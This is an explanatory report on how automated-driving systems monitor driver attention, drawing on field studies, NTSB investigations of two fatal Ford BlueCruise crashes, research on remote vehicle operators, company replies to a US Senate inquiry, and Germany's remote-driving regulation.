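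Four of the 14 drivers ignored alerts long enough to be locked out of Autopilot. This happened 16 times in all, 12 of them to one driver. Nine lockouts happened in the first week and one in the fourth. The lockouts may have deterred these drivers, or the drivers may have learned the timing. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes of a lockout, two of them after just 2 seconds.

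### Four weeks with a Volvo

The other study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), compared Level 2 driving with manual driving by the same people. Twenty-nine drivers from the Boston area borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required them to keep their hands on the wheel.

Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. After the first update the automatic steering switched itself off less often, and after the second the reminders to hold the wheel became more insistent. The table shows how much of their time on motorways drivers spent using a phone, operating the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar.

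| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update (10 people) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| After the first update (10) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The first two groups were cautious with Pilot Assist at first, and in the first two weeks they were less distracted with it than without it. They then became about three times as likely to be doing something else. The third group was distracted about a third of the time from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary of both studies, describes all three groups as more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, which is true of all three only in the last two weeks.

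Some of these percentages come from very little driving. The second group used Pilot Assist for only about 0.6 hours in total in the last two weeks, so the 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction. The third group's figures are more reliable because they come from 26 hours of Pilot Assist use over the four weeks.

The most distracted group had the most insistent reminders, but the reminders may not have caused the distraction. The researchers had recruited this group based on how many motorway miles they drove, and had trained them with an emphasis on the system's benefits, while the earlier groups heard more about its limits. Pilot Assist's reminders also depended on steering force, so they could not respond to a driver who kept one hand on the wheel while eating.

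Neither study included drivers who got no reminders, and such drivers might have been even more distracted. In the test-track experiment that Vasquez analysed, prompts after 7 seconds got more drivers to look up during a silent failure. The field studies don't contradict this, but they suggest that over several weeks drivers learn to satisfy whatever the car measures. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, similarly said in the IIHS summary that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

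### From the wheel to the eyes

A camera measures attention more directly, but it helps only if the system acts on the footage. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The safety operator had been looking at a phone. A camera in the car was filming the operator, but no system used the footage to give a warning.

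Ford's BlueCruise uses its camera to give warnings. It is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph (129 km/h) on motorways Ford has mapped. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers how the system works and two fatal crashes in early 2024. The NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules.

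The camera sits on top of the steering column and tracks the driver's head and eyes. Only a gaze towards the windscreen counts as looking at the road. When the driver looks away, the car responds in stages:

- After 5 seconds, it shows a message and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, where the message appears, the chime waits another 3 seconds.
- If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
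- If that fails too, it brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane markings.

The timer normally resets to zero once the driver looks ahead for 0.2 seconds, the same minimum as in UN Regulation 171, no matter how long the driver had been looking away.

### The last seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) with hands-free BlueCruise on. It did not brake or swerve before hitting a Honda CR-V stopped in the same lane, and the Honda's driver died.

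This was a silent failure. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not activate. Avoiding the Honda therefore depended on the driver, who had enough time to react. The road was lit, the Honda was visible from about 400 metres away (12 seconds at this speed), and a driver ahead had changed lanes to avoid it.

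The Ford's driver told police he had been following directions to a charging station, and these would have appeared on the central screen. The monitoring system recorded his gaze for the last 5 seconds. The table applies Ford's timer and AttenD to that recording. AttenD uses a 2-second buffer of attention that drains while the driver looks away. The table assumes that the first glance began when the recording did, and that AttenD's buffer was full at that moment and refills as fast as it drains.

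| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | For how long | Ford's timer at the end | AttenD's buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 0.9 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | Empty |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 0.3 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | Empty |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 0.1 s |

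The driver looked at the screen for 4 of the 5 seconds, but Ford's timer never passed 1.6 seconds. The system gave no alert and classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. AttenD's buffer would have run out 2.3 seconds before impact.

(Another passage in the NTSB report puts his forward glances at no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The breakdown in the table comes from the report's analysis section and adds up to exactly 5 seconds.)

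The Ford had also alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert came after he had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds, or at least 8 if he had been looking at the instrument display. Adding these two glances to the final 4 seconds, the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

That estimate is probably too high for the glances on record. The glance that triggered the 29-second alert began at least 34 seconds before impact, so most of it falls outside the 30 seconds. Counting only the documented glance time within the 30 seconds gives 10 to 13 seconds. He may also have looked away at other times, but the gaze record doesn't go back that far.

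### Would another rule have helped?

Euro NCAP's limits are 3 seconds of looking away at once or 10 within 30, with a 2-second look at the road to reset the total. Applying them and the other rules to the whole half-minute requires some assumptions:

- Each alert came after 5 seconds of looking away, which fits a driver looking at the central screen. The long glance before the second alert then began 13 seconds before impact.
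- Only glances that the records document count.
- AttenD's buffer was full when the long glance began, and again 5 seconds before impact.
- After a warning, the driver takes 2 seconds to respond and can then brake at up to 8 m/s².

The response time comes from a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites. Drivers in the study took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard when they had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, and 1.5 seconds when they had looked for less than 1.1 seconds.

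| Rule | Warning before impact | Distance left | Result if the driver responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttenD, during the long glance | 11 s | 367 m | Stops, braking at 1.9 m/s² |
| Euro NCAP, 3 seconds at once | 10 s | 334 m | Stops, braking at 2.1 m/s² |
| Ford's timer (the actual alert) | 8 s | 267 m | Stops, braking at 2.8 m/s² |
| Euro NCAP total, if it did not reset between the alerts | 8 s | 267 m | Stops, braking at 2.8 m/s² |
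| Euro NCAP total, if it did reset | 2.4 s at best, perhaps never | 80 m at best | Hits the Honda at 108 km/h |
| AttenD, during the last 5 seconds | 2.3 s | 77 m | Hits the Honda at 111 km/h |
| Ford's timer, during the last 5 seconds | Never | – | – |

Euro NCAP's 30-second total depends on where the driver looked in the 16 seconds between the first alert and the start of the next long glance. If he never looked at the road for 2 seconds in a row, the two long glances add up to 10 seconds just as the second one triggers Ford's alert. If he did, which seems quite likely, the count restarts and may never reach 10 seconds. The total would therefore not necessarily have flagged him, although the crash looks like the kind of case it is meant for.

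At this speed, each second of earlier warning gives the driver another 33 metres. A driver who takes 2 seconds to respond needs the warning at least 4.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. AttenD's warning in the final seconds would have come too late for the driver to stop. Even if the driver had responded in 1.5 seconds, the car would have hit the Honda at about 94 km/h, though with 38% less kinetic energy.

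However, the driver got an alert 8 seconds before impact, when fairly gentle braking would have stopped the car. He must have looked up within the next 3 seconds, because otherwise the alerts would have continued. Then he went back to the screen. A warning 2 or 3 seconds earlier might have ended the same way, so a late alert was probably not the main problem.

Drivers often can't tell from a quick look that a car ahead is stationary. At a distance, it looks much like a moving car until its image begins to grow, and on a quiet motorway drivers don't expect a stopped car in their lane. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of them, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious.

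The reset rule is therefore at least as important as the 5-second limit. If the alert had continued until he had watched the road for 2 full seconds, he would have had a much better chance of noticing how fast the Honda was getting closer. He might still have assumed that the car would brake, like the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

### A phone in the line of sight

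The Philadelphia crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. Another Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise on was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45 mph. It hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. The Ford's sensors first registered the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact.

The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from the same camera, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone. Investigators had a test driver sit in a matching position in the same vehicle model. Whenever he looked at a phone in his line of sight to the road, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen.

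The camera can estimate the direction of a driver's gaze, but a driver looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen is facing the same way as one looking through the windscreen. The camera couldn't see the phone from its position on the steering column. None of the time rules would have helped, because they would all have counted zero seconds of looking away. Detecting the phone would probably require a camera in another place and software that recognises objects as well as gaze.

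It isn't certain that she was looking at the phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and the investigators could not examine the phone itself. She was also drunk. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction, not impairment, so it could also have rated a drunk driver staring blankly at the road as attentive.

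Speed left the driver less time to react. With nothing in the way, a driver on that curve could see the stopped cars from at least 160 metres away, which is 5 seconds at 71 mph and nearly 8 at 45 mph. A sober driver with that view who responded in 2 seconds and braked at 8 m/s² could have stopped from 71 mph with at least 33 metres to spare. But another car had just swerved out of the lane ahead and had probably blocked the view for part of that time. Her car had alerted her to look back at the road 26 seconds before impact and recorded her eyes as back on the road 3 seconds later, but again the alert did not prevent the crash.

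### Ford's reply

In a statement quoted in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Ford said the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford also called alcohol a key factor in the crashes and promised to seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations.

The person supervising BlueCruise was drunk only in the Philadelphia crash. In San Antonio, police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. The driver of the stationary Honda had a very high blood alcohol level, which may be why the car had stopped there.

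Ford's point about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the monitoring system apparently worked as designed in both crashes and the NTSB objects to the design. The NTSB recommends that Ford's new cars add up short glances over a longer period, distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone in front of it, and space alerts so that drivers spend less time looking away. According to the reporter Shepardson, NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending when the NTSB announced its findings.

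The monitoring will soon have to cover more driving situations. The second generation of BlueCruise will handle motorway interchanges and merges under the driver's supervision, as Levin reported in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*.

### Why crash rates don't settle it

The two crashes show how monitoring can fail but not how often it succeeds, because there is usually no crash to investigate when an alert makes a driver look up and brake in time. The crashes also don't show how the same drivers would have behaved without BlueCruise, or with BlueCruise but no alerts.

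Comparing crashes with distance driven does not help much either. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have covered a billion miles hands-free with BlueCruise. From July 2021 to the end of 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to NHTSA, three of them fatal. Dividing the miles by the fatal crashes gives roughly one fatal crash per 330 million miles, but the crash count may well be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Hands-free miles are also all on motorways, which have the lowest fatal crash rate of any kind of road.

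IIHS has compared crash rates more directly and found that Level 2 systems did not lower them. This suggests that Level 2 doesn't make driving safer overall, and Reagan and colleagues also consider it unclear whether drivers are safer with it than without it. But the finding is weak evidence about monitoring alone, because monitoring comes bundled with automatic steering and speed control. If the automation leads drivers to look away and the alerts bring some of them back, the two effects could cancel out, and monitoring would be preventing crashes even though the overall rate stayed the same.

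The effect would also be hard to see in overall crash rates because drivers use Level 2 for only part of their driving. If 10% of a car's crashes would normally happen while the system is on, and good monitoring prevented a fifth of those, the car's total crash rate would fall by only 2%.

Comparing carmakers with strict and lenient monitoring is difficult because their systems differ in other ways. For example, the NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when the car let them share the steering than when it held the centre of the lane by itself. A carmaker's lower crash rate could therefore come from shared steering rather than stricter monitoring.

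The clearest test would change only the monitoring. A carmaker could send a software update with a stricter reset rule to a random half of its cars. To have a good chance of detecting a 25% reduction in crashes that happen while the system is on, it would need to record roughly 220 such crashes in the unchanged cars and 165 in the updated ones. That total is about eleven times the number Ford reported in four and a half years, so a single carmaker would probably have to count minor crashes as well, or several would have to run the test together.

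## How does attention affect remote drivers and supervisors?

Distraction can delay remote staff by several seconds, as it does drivers inside the vehicle. The danger depends mainly on what the vehicle does in the meantime. If a driverless car has stopped and sent staff a question, a late answer only holds it up a little, but a remote driver who looks away while steering could hit someone. There is much less research on remote staff than on drivers inside the vehicle, and some of the most relevant studies involved fewer than ten operators.

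### What changes at a distance

A remote driver sees everything slightly late, because the picture has to travel from the vehicle's camera to the screen. Every steering or braking command then has to travel back. If this takes 0.3 seconds in total, a car at 50 km/h moves 4.2 metres during the delay, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. The delay also affects each later correction, since a driver who turns the wheel and sees no result may turn it further and then have to undo the excess.

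*Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects in a simulator. Six trained research staff took turns driving remotely for 51 passengers. Each passenger rode once with a good connection and once with a poor one, and another car cut in on every ride. The poor connection had an average round-trip delay of 300 milliseconds, varying by about 100 milliseconds, and lost 2% of the data.

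With the poor connection, the measure of large steering inputs rose from 55% to 76%. Lane crossings in the minute before the other car cut in also rose, from about 15 to 24, so control was worse even when nothing unusual was happening. As the car cut in, the drivers' gaze spread out, perhaps because they were searching for information they could trust. Afterwards they looked around less widely than before the event, whereas with a good connection they looked around more widely.

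The steering and lane results are fairly convincing, at least for these six people. The gaze results are weaker because the researchers calculated 1,422 measures, and chance alone would make about 34 of them look as strong as the weakest of these gaze results. The experiment also can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of lost data.

Screens usually show less than a driver could see from inside the vehicle, and a remote driver can't feel the vehicle brake or hit a kerb. *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), which reports a trial by Newcastle University, cites earlier research in which remote drivers wanted a wider field of vision and better feedback about motion. Feeling motion helps a driver pay attention as well as control the vehicle. An unexpected lurch can make a distracted driver in a car look up, but only the screens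 and speakers can alert a remote driver at a desk.

Remote staff may also have to understand a scene with no prior context. A driver who has been reading has still been travelling along the road and may remember some of the traffic, whereas a remote assistant may have been dealing with a different car in another city a few seconds earlier.

In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml timed how long this kind of help takes. In a laboratory, 18 people aged 19 to 35 watched videos of streets where an automated vehicle had asked for assistance. They helped by saying what kind of obstacle the vehicle faced, drawing a path around the obstacle or tapping points along a path. These methods took 28, 34 and 36 seconds on average, from accepting the request to submitting the answer, though the differences could be due to chance. People got faster with practice, probably in part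 because they saw the same six scenes three times. Real assistants would face new scenes but would also have more training.

### Who has to watch, and who only has to answer

Remote drivers and remote supervisors have to watch continuously, while a remote assistant only has to be available when a vehicle asks for help.

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes an assistance system of this kind for Aurora, an American driverless-truck company. A truck might send a request for help with an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to keep itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. An inattentive assistant could therefore leave a truck parked at the roadside, which has its own risks, but the truck doesn't rely on the assistant to avoid a collision.

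A remote assistant has almost no chance of catching a silent failure, because a vehicle that misinterprets the road without detecting the error doesn't request help.

Some staff have to switch from assisting to driving. Tesla said in its reply to the same request for information that its assistants normally wait for requests, but can drive a robotaxi as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At 10 mph, the car moves 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay, so delay is much less of a problem than on a motorway. But the assistant has to go from answering questions to watching the road continuously, at short notice and in a place they may not know.

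### Reading while an automated truck drives

The Newcastle trial measured how much a distracting task delays a remote driver of a real vehicle. The vehicle, a 40-tonne automated truck converted from an electric tractor unit, carried goods between a logistics site and Nissan's factory in north-east England with a safety driver on board. At some points on the route, the truck prompted the remote driver for a "go" or "no go" decision. At others, it stopped at the limits of its automation and prompted the remote driver to take over.

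While the truck drove itself, the remote driver either watched the screens or read from a hand-held tablet. The researchers started timing when the remote driver received authorisation to act on a request. They recorded the first response, either a hand movement or speech, and then the decision or the start of remote driving.

| | Watching the screens | Reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 2.9 s | 8.2 s | +5.3 s |
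| Decision or start of remote driving | 6.1 s | 10.3 s | +4.2 s |
| Time between the two | 3.2 s | 2.1 s | −1.1 s |

The last row, calculated by subtraction, suggests that the delay came from the remote driver being slow to begin responding after reading. Once they had begun, they reached a decision about a second sooner than when they had been watching. They may have been thinking about the situation while they put down the tablet, or hurried and checked less. The trial did not measure how good the decisions were.

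Some of the delay was probably physical. In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device slowed in-car takeovers by over a second, and the Newcastle researchers mention the time needed to put the tablet down. Reading on one of the workstation's own screens might have caused a shorter delay.

These figures may describe very few people. *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* doesn't give the number of participants, but it says that few trained remote drivers were available and mostly refers to "the remote driver" in the singular. It also reports no statistical test of the differences. The trial is good evidence that reading can cause a delay of several seconds, but the delay could be quite different for other people.

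The truck had already stopped before it handed over control, so the extra 5 seconds made the takeover later but not obviously more dangerous. If a remote supervisor had to stop a truck moving at 30 km/h, the same delay would let it travel another 44 metres.

The remote driver also wore eye-tracking glasses. When watching, they looked at several screens but longest at the road ahead. When reading, they looked at both the tablet and the screens, so they were still monitoring to some extent. They held their gaze on one spot longest when driving remotely, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher mental workload.

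### Awake but not looking

People who supervise automated vehicles can be wide awake and still miss things they should check. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied all eight operators of a small shuttle service in Linköping, Sweden. These operators ride on board, so they have a full view of the street and can feel the shuttle move. Remote supervisors lack both the full view and the sense of motion, so the results are only an indirect guide to remote supervision.

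The shuttles travel at about 13 km/h through a university campus and a nearby suburb. The operators wore eye-tracking glasses for three laps near the start of a shift and three near the end. The researchers then judged from the video where a careful operator would have needed to look. The operators failed to look left in 21% of the situations that called for it, right in 38%, and behind the shuttle in 58%.

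Sleepiness doesn't seem to explain this, because the operators were generally alert during these laps. In a separate two-month study at the same site, 27% of shifts followed a night with less than six hours of sleep, but operators were clearly sleepy on only 1% of shifts. A system that detects only drowsiness would probably have missed most of the lapses in looking.

Operators might reasonably skip some of these glances and leave that checking to the shuttle, which is slow and brakes readily for obstacles. But relying on automation because it is reliable is also how people become poor supervisors of it, and the researchers expect operators to find it harder to stay aware as their confidence in the vehicles grows.

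Companies that test automated vehicles have developed programmes to keep their safety drivers alert. Ahlström and colleagues cite guidance that combines training, rules for reporting fatigue, live checks on vigilance, extra tasks to keep drivers engaged, and schedules that adapt to how tired they are. They argue that no quick technical fix makes operators more vigilant and that all these measures are needed together. Much of this could apply to a remote centre, where breaks would be easier to arrange because a colleague is usually nearby.

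### Watching several vehicles at once

A supervisor with several vehicles has to decide which one to look at, and a display can help by showing which may be in trouble. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested such a display at Coventry University. Twenty-four people each supervised simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles, with 15 minutes for each fleet size. The vehicles appeared as videos on one 50-inch screen. Participants had to spot any stuck vehicle and pass it to another operator, but did not have to solve the problem themselves.

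Each video had a coloured border, a text message from the vehicle and a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary. A green border meant that the vehicle was moving. The border turned amber after 10 seconds at a standstill, to indicate that the stop was probably temporary. A red border meant that the vehicle might be unable to continue.

Bogg and Birrell left the amber border alert out of the last stop in each session to test whether it helped. Without it, people stepped in more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't. Bogg and Birrell had expected people to miss more vehicles that needed help. The alert seems to have reassured people that the vehicle had detected the stop and was handling it.

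This makes the alert useful for avoiding needless interventions, but it could be dangerous if a stuck vehicle wrongly classes its stop as temporary, because the alert would then indicate that no help is needed. Supervisors also relied heavily on the vehicles' messages. They stepped in 92% of the time when a vehicle sent a help request and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't, so they may have been poor at catching failures that the vehicles didn't report.

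The main result may have another explanation. Without the alert, the border presumably stayed green while the video showed a stationary vehicle, so a supervisor might reasonably suspect a fault. The experiment might therefore show how people react to a display that seems broken, rather than how they would manage with one that never had an amber alert.

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely supervisors were to step in. Over half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. The supervisors were paying attention, but they couldn't see what the passengers were doing, and some began to suspect a malfunction. Supervisors suggested adding a camera inside the vehicle or sending more frequent messages.

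The alert responded to the vehicle's state, not to where the supervisor was looking. A display that tracked the supervisor's gaze could highlight a vehicle they had not looked at for a minute. Bogg and Birrell did not test such a display, and they analysed whether people stepped in, not how quickly.

### What companies told the Senate

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, summarises their answers. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help, and the report found no federal standards for remote assistance.

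Waymo replied that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. A car sends a question to whichever suitable assistant is free, so assistants don't each watch 43 cars. The car usually resolves the question itself before the assistant answers. About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in the Philippines.

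The table combines the replies with the delays in the Senate report. The delays are one-way averages unless the table says otherwise.

| Company | Network delay | Working hours and breaks | How it deals with inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks | Limits phones and irrelevant conversation |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 | 7¾-hour shifts, 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work | Keeps phones out of reach, blocks web browsing, managers observe |
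| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not disclosed | Supervisors on site |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not disclosed | Fatigue programme |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | 7½ hours of work, two 15-minute breaks and lunch | Software that detects inattention |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Typically 9-hour shifts | Bans personal devices, lets assistants log out when tired |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | Regular breaks and lunch | Supervisors watch performance live |

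Only Tesla mentions software that detects inattention, and it doesn't say what the software measures or how well it works. The other companies rely on workplace rules and managers. Those measures could work quite well, since keeping phones in lockers removes a source of distraction, but they can't detect an assistant who is staring at the screen and thinking about something else.

Aurora expects its assistants to concentrate through shifts over four hours longer than May Mobility's. Both companies' assistants respond to requests, so Mackworth's half-hour limit for watching a display on which little happens is not a good standard for them. But 12 hours is a long time to remain ready to make a good decision, especially at night.

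Companies also depend on tired staff to report their fatigue. Aurora promises not to punish anyone who does. Tesla says assistants who report fatigue don't have to continue working, but also that drowsy or fatigued driving can lead to dismissal. An assistant who has already made a mistake might therefore not admit to being tired.

The Senate report is particularly critical of Waymo's overseas staff, partly because their connection is slower. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second, the added delay from the Philippines, affects every correction when a person is steering, but probably matters little when staff take several seconds to answer a request from a stationary car. In the Newcastle trial, reading delayed the first response by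 about 50 times as much.

### A wrong answer at a school bus

Most research on remote staff measures how quickly they respond, but a quick response can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an example from Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

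The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus illegally.

The NTSB's findings are preliminary and don't explain the assistant's answer. The assistant may not have been paying attention, may have had a poor picture, or may have misread the question. A recording of the assistant's gaze could help distinguish these possibilities by showing whether they looked at the stop arms.

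Neither a slow connection nor the lack of an American driving licence seems a likely explanation, though the Senate report suggests that either might have contributed. The assistant was in the United States, where Waymo requires its assistants to hold a licence. The bus was stationary with its signals on, so a picture delayed by a fraction of a second would have looked almost the same.

The case also weakens the companies' assurance that their vehicles will reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but rejecting an answer is harder when the car requested it because its software was uncertain. Here the car had acted safely on its own, and the human answer made its behaviour worse. For such questions, a company could require two assistants to agree before the car moves, though this would add to their workload.

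### When waiting matters as much as attention

An attentive assistant is no help to a car if all the assistants are busy. The average number of busy assistants is

busy assistants = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per answer / 3,600

Waymo doesn't disclose how often its cars request help or how long an answer takes, so this example assumes 3,000 cars and 30 seconds per answer. If each car made one request an hour, an average of 25 of the 70 assistants on duty would be busy. At 2.5 requests an hour, the average would be 62.5.

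In the second case, 7.5 assistants are free on average, but requests arrive unevenly, so sometimes all 70 are busy at once. The table uses a standard queueing formula, Erlang C, which assumes that requests arrive at random, that the length of answers varies widely around the average, and that any assistant can take any request.

| Requests per car per hour | Assistants busy on average | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
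|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Almost none | Under 1 s |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.5 s |
| 2.5 | 62.5 | 26% | 4 s |
| 2.7 | 67.5 | 68% | 12 s |
| 2.8 | 70 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

The average wait in the last column is the time per answer divided by the average number of free assistants. At 2.5 requests an hour, that is 30 / 7.5 = 4 seconds, about as long as reading delayed decisions in the Newcastle trial. If demand were slightly higher, waiting would add more delay than reading.

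A distracted assistant can also delay cars waiting in the queue, not just the one they are helping. If every answer took 4.2 seconds longer because the assistants had been reading, 2.5 requests an hour would require 71.3 assistants, more than are on duty, and the queue would keep growing. If only a quarter of answers took that much longer, the average wait for cars in the queue would rise from 4 to about 6 seconds.

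Assistants have the most opportunity to become distracted when requests are infrequent, which is when distraction affects the queue least. At one request per car per hour, each assistant has an average of 54 seconds between answers, which is long enough to start reading something. At 2.5 requests per car per hour, the average gap is less than 4 seconds, so assistants are more likely to be tired than distracted by a tablet. A company that monitored only for distraction could miss fatigue, the greater risk at busy times.

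The assumed 30 seconds is close to the 28 to 36 seconds that Nick and colleagues measured for choosing a way past an obstacle. At 36 seconds per answer, 2.5 requests an hour from each car would keep 75 assistants busy. Waymo says its average response takes "a matter of seconds". Some of its requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean, so its average may be much lower. The assumed number of requests could also be too high. With 400,000 paid trips a week, one request an hour from every car, day and night, would come to about 1.3 per trip.

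On the other hand, Waymo trains assistants for particular kinds of request, so not every assistant can answer every request. If it split the 70 assistants and the requests into two equal groups, cars that had to wait would wait an average of 8 seconds instead of 4. A flood or a power cut could also make many cars ask for help at once. If 500 did, the last would wait three and a half minutes, however attentive the assistants were.

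Companies can respond by adding staff or reducing demand. Zoox wrote in its reply that it tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more assistants, moves requests to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. Measuring how long cars wait would be easier than measuring attention, and in a busy centre it might be more useful.

### Germany's rules for remote drivers

Germany requires remote driving stations to monitor attention. The rule is in the transport ministry's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires after five years. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes it as a framework for testing remote driving on public roads. The regulation covers only remote driving and leaves Germany's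 separate rules for automated vehicles unchanged.

Remote drivers in Germany must be at least 21, have held the right driving licence for three years, and meet the same physical and mental fitness standards as professional passenger drivers. Their training must cover network delay, the motion sickness that screens can cause, and how workload affects situation awareness. They must follow the normal limits on driving hours and may drive only one vehicle at a time. The vehicle's operator must also check regularly that the remote driver can still drive safely.

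The remote driver takes a breath test for alcohol before starting work and must confirm they are ready before taking control of a vehicle. From then on, the workstation must continuously check that they are at the workstation and attentive. If they leave, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop. If they seem inattentive, the workstation warns them, and the vehicle stops if they don't react.

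The regulation sets no time limit for looking away. It refers to the EU's requirements for drowsiness and attention warnings, which are separate from the EU distraction rule and its 3.5-second limit. A workstation might therefore comply by detecting tiredness, without timing each glance at a phone. That would be a serious gap, because the remote driver in the Newcastle trial was slow after reading, and the Swedish shuttle operators missed things while awake.

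The rules on delay are more precise. The time for the picture to reach the screen and the time for a command to reach the vehicle may not exceed 0.2 seconds in total unless the vehicle slows down. The new speed has to keep the distance travelled during the delay the same as before:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay in seconds

At 80 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a vehicle travels 4.4 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow to 64 km/h. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds when the vehicle reaches that speed, the calculation is repeated and gives 51 km/h, so a lasting connection problem keeps reducing the speed.

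Other requirements are meant to restore some of what the remote driver loses. For cars and small vans, the screens must show a horizontal view of at least 210 degrees. The station must also play sounds from around the vehicle, which the driver can't switch off, and display the estimated stopping distance with the delay included.

It isn't clear whether monitoring remote drivers' attention makes them respond faster. None of the experiments on remote staff described here measured how live monitoring affects response time. Han and colleagues analysed gaze only afterwards, to see how a poor connection affects it, and the Newcastle researchers used gaze to compare watching with reading. The studies of attention reminders in cars make a benefit plausible, but a remote driver has different things to look at and can't feel the vehicle move.

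The German regulation requires operators to have independent researchers study the effects on traffic safety and on the remote drivers, with annual reports and a final report three years after the operator registers a vehicle. The first final reports are due in December 2028 at the earliest. These studies can't compare remote drivers with and without monitoring, because every remote driver on German roads will have it. Researchers could make that comparison in a simulator.
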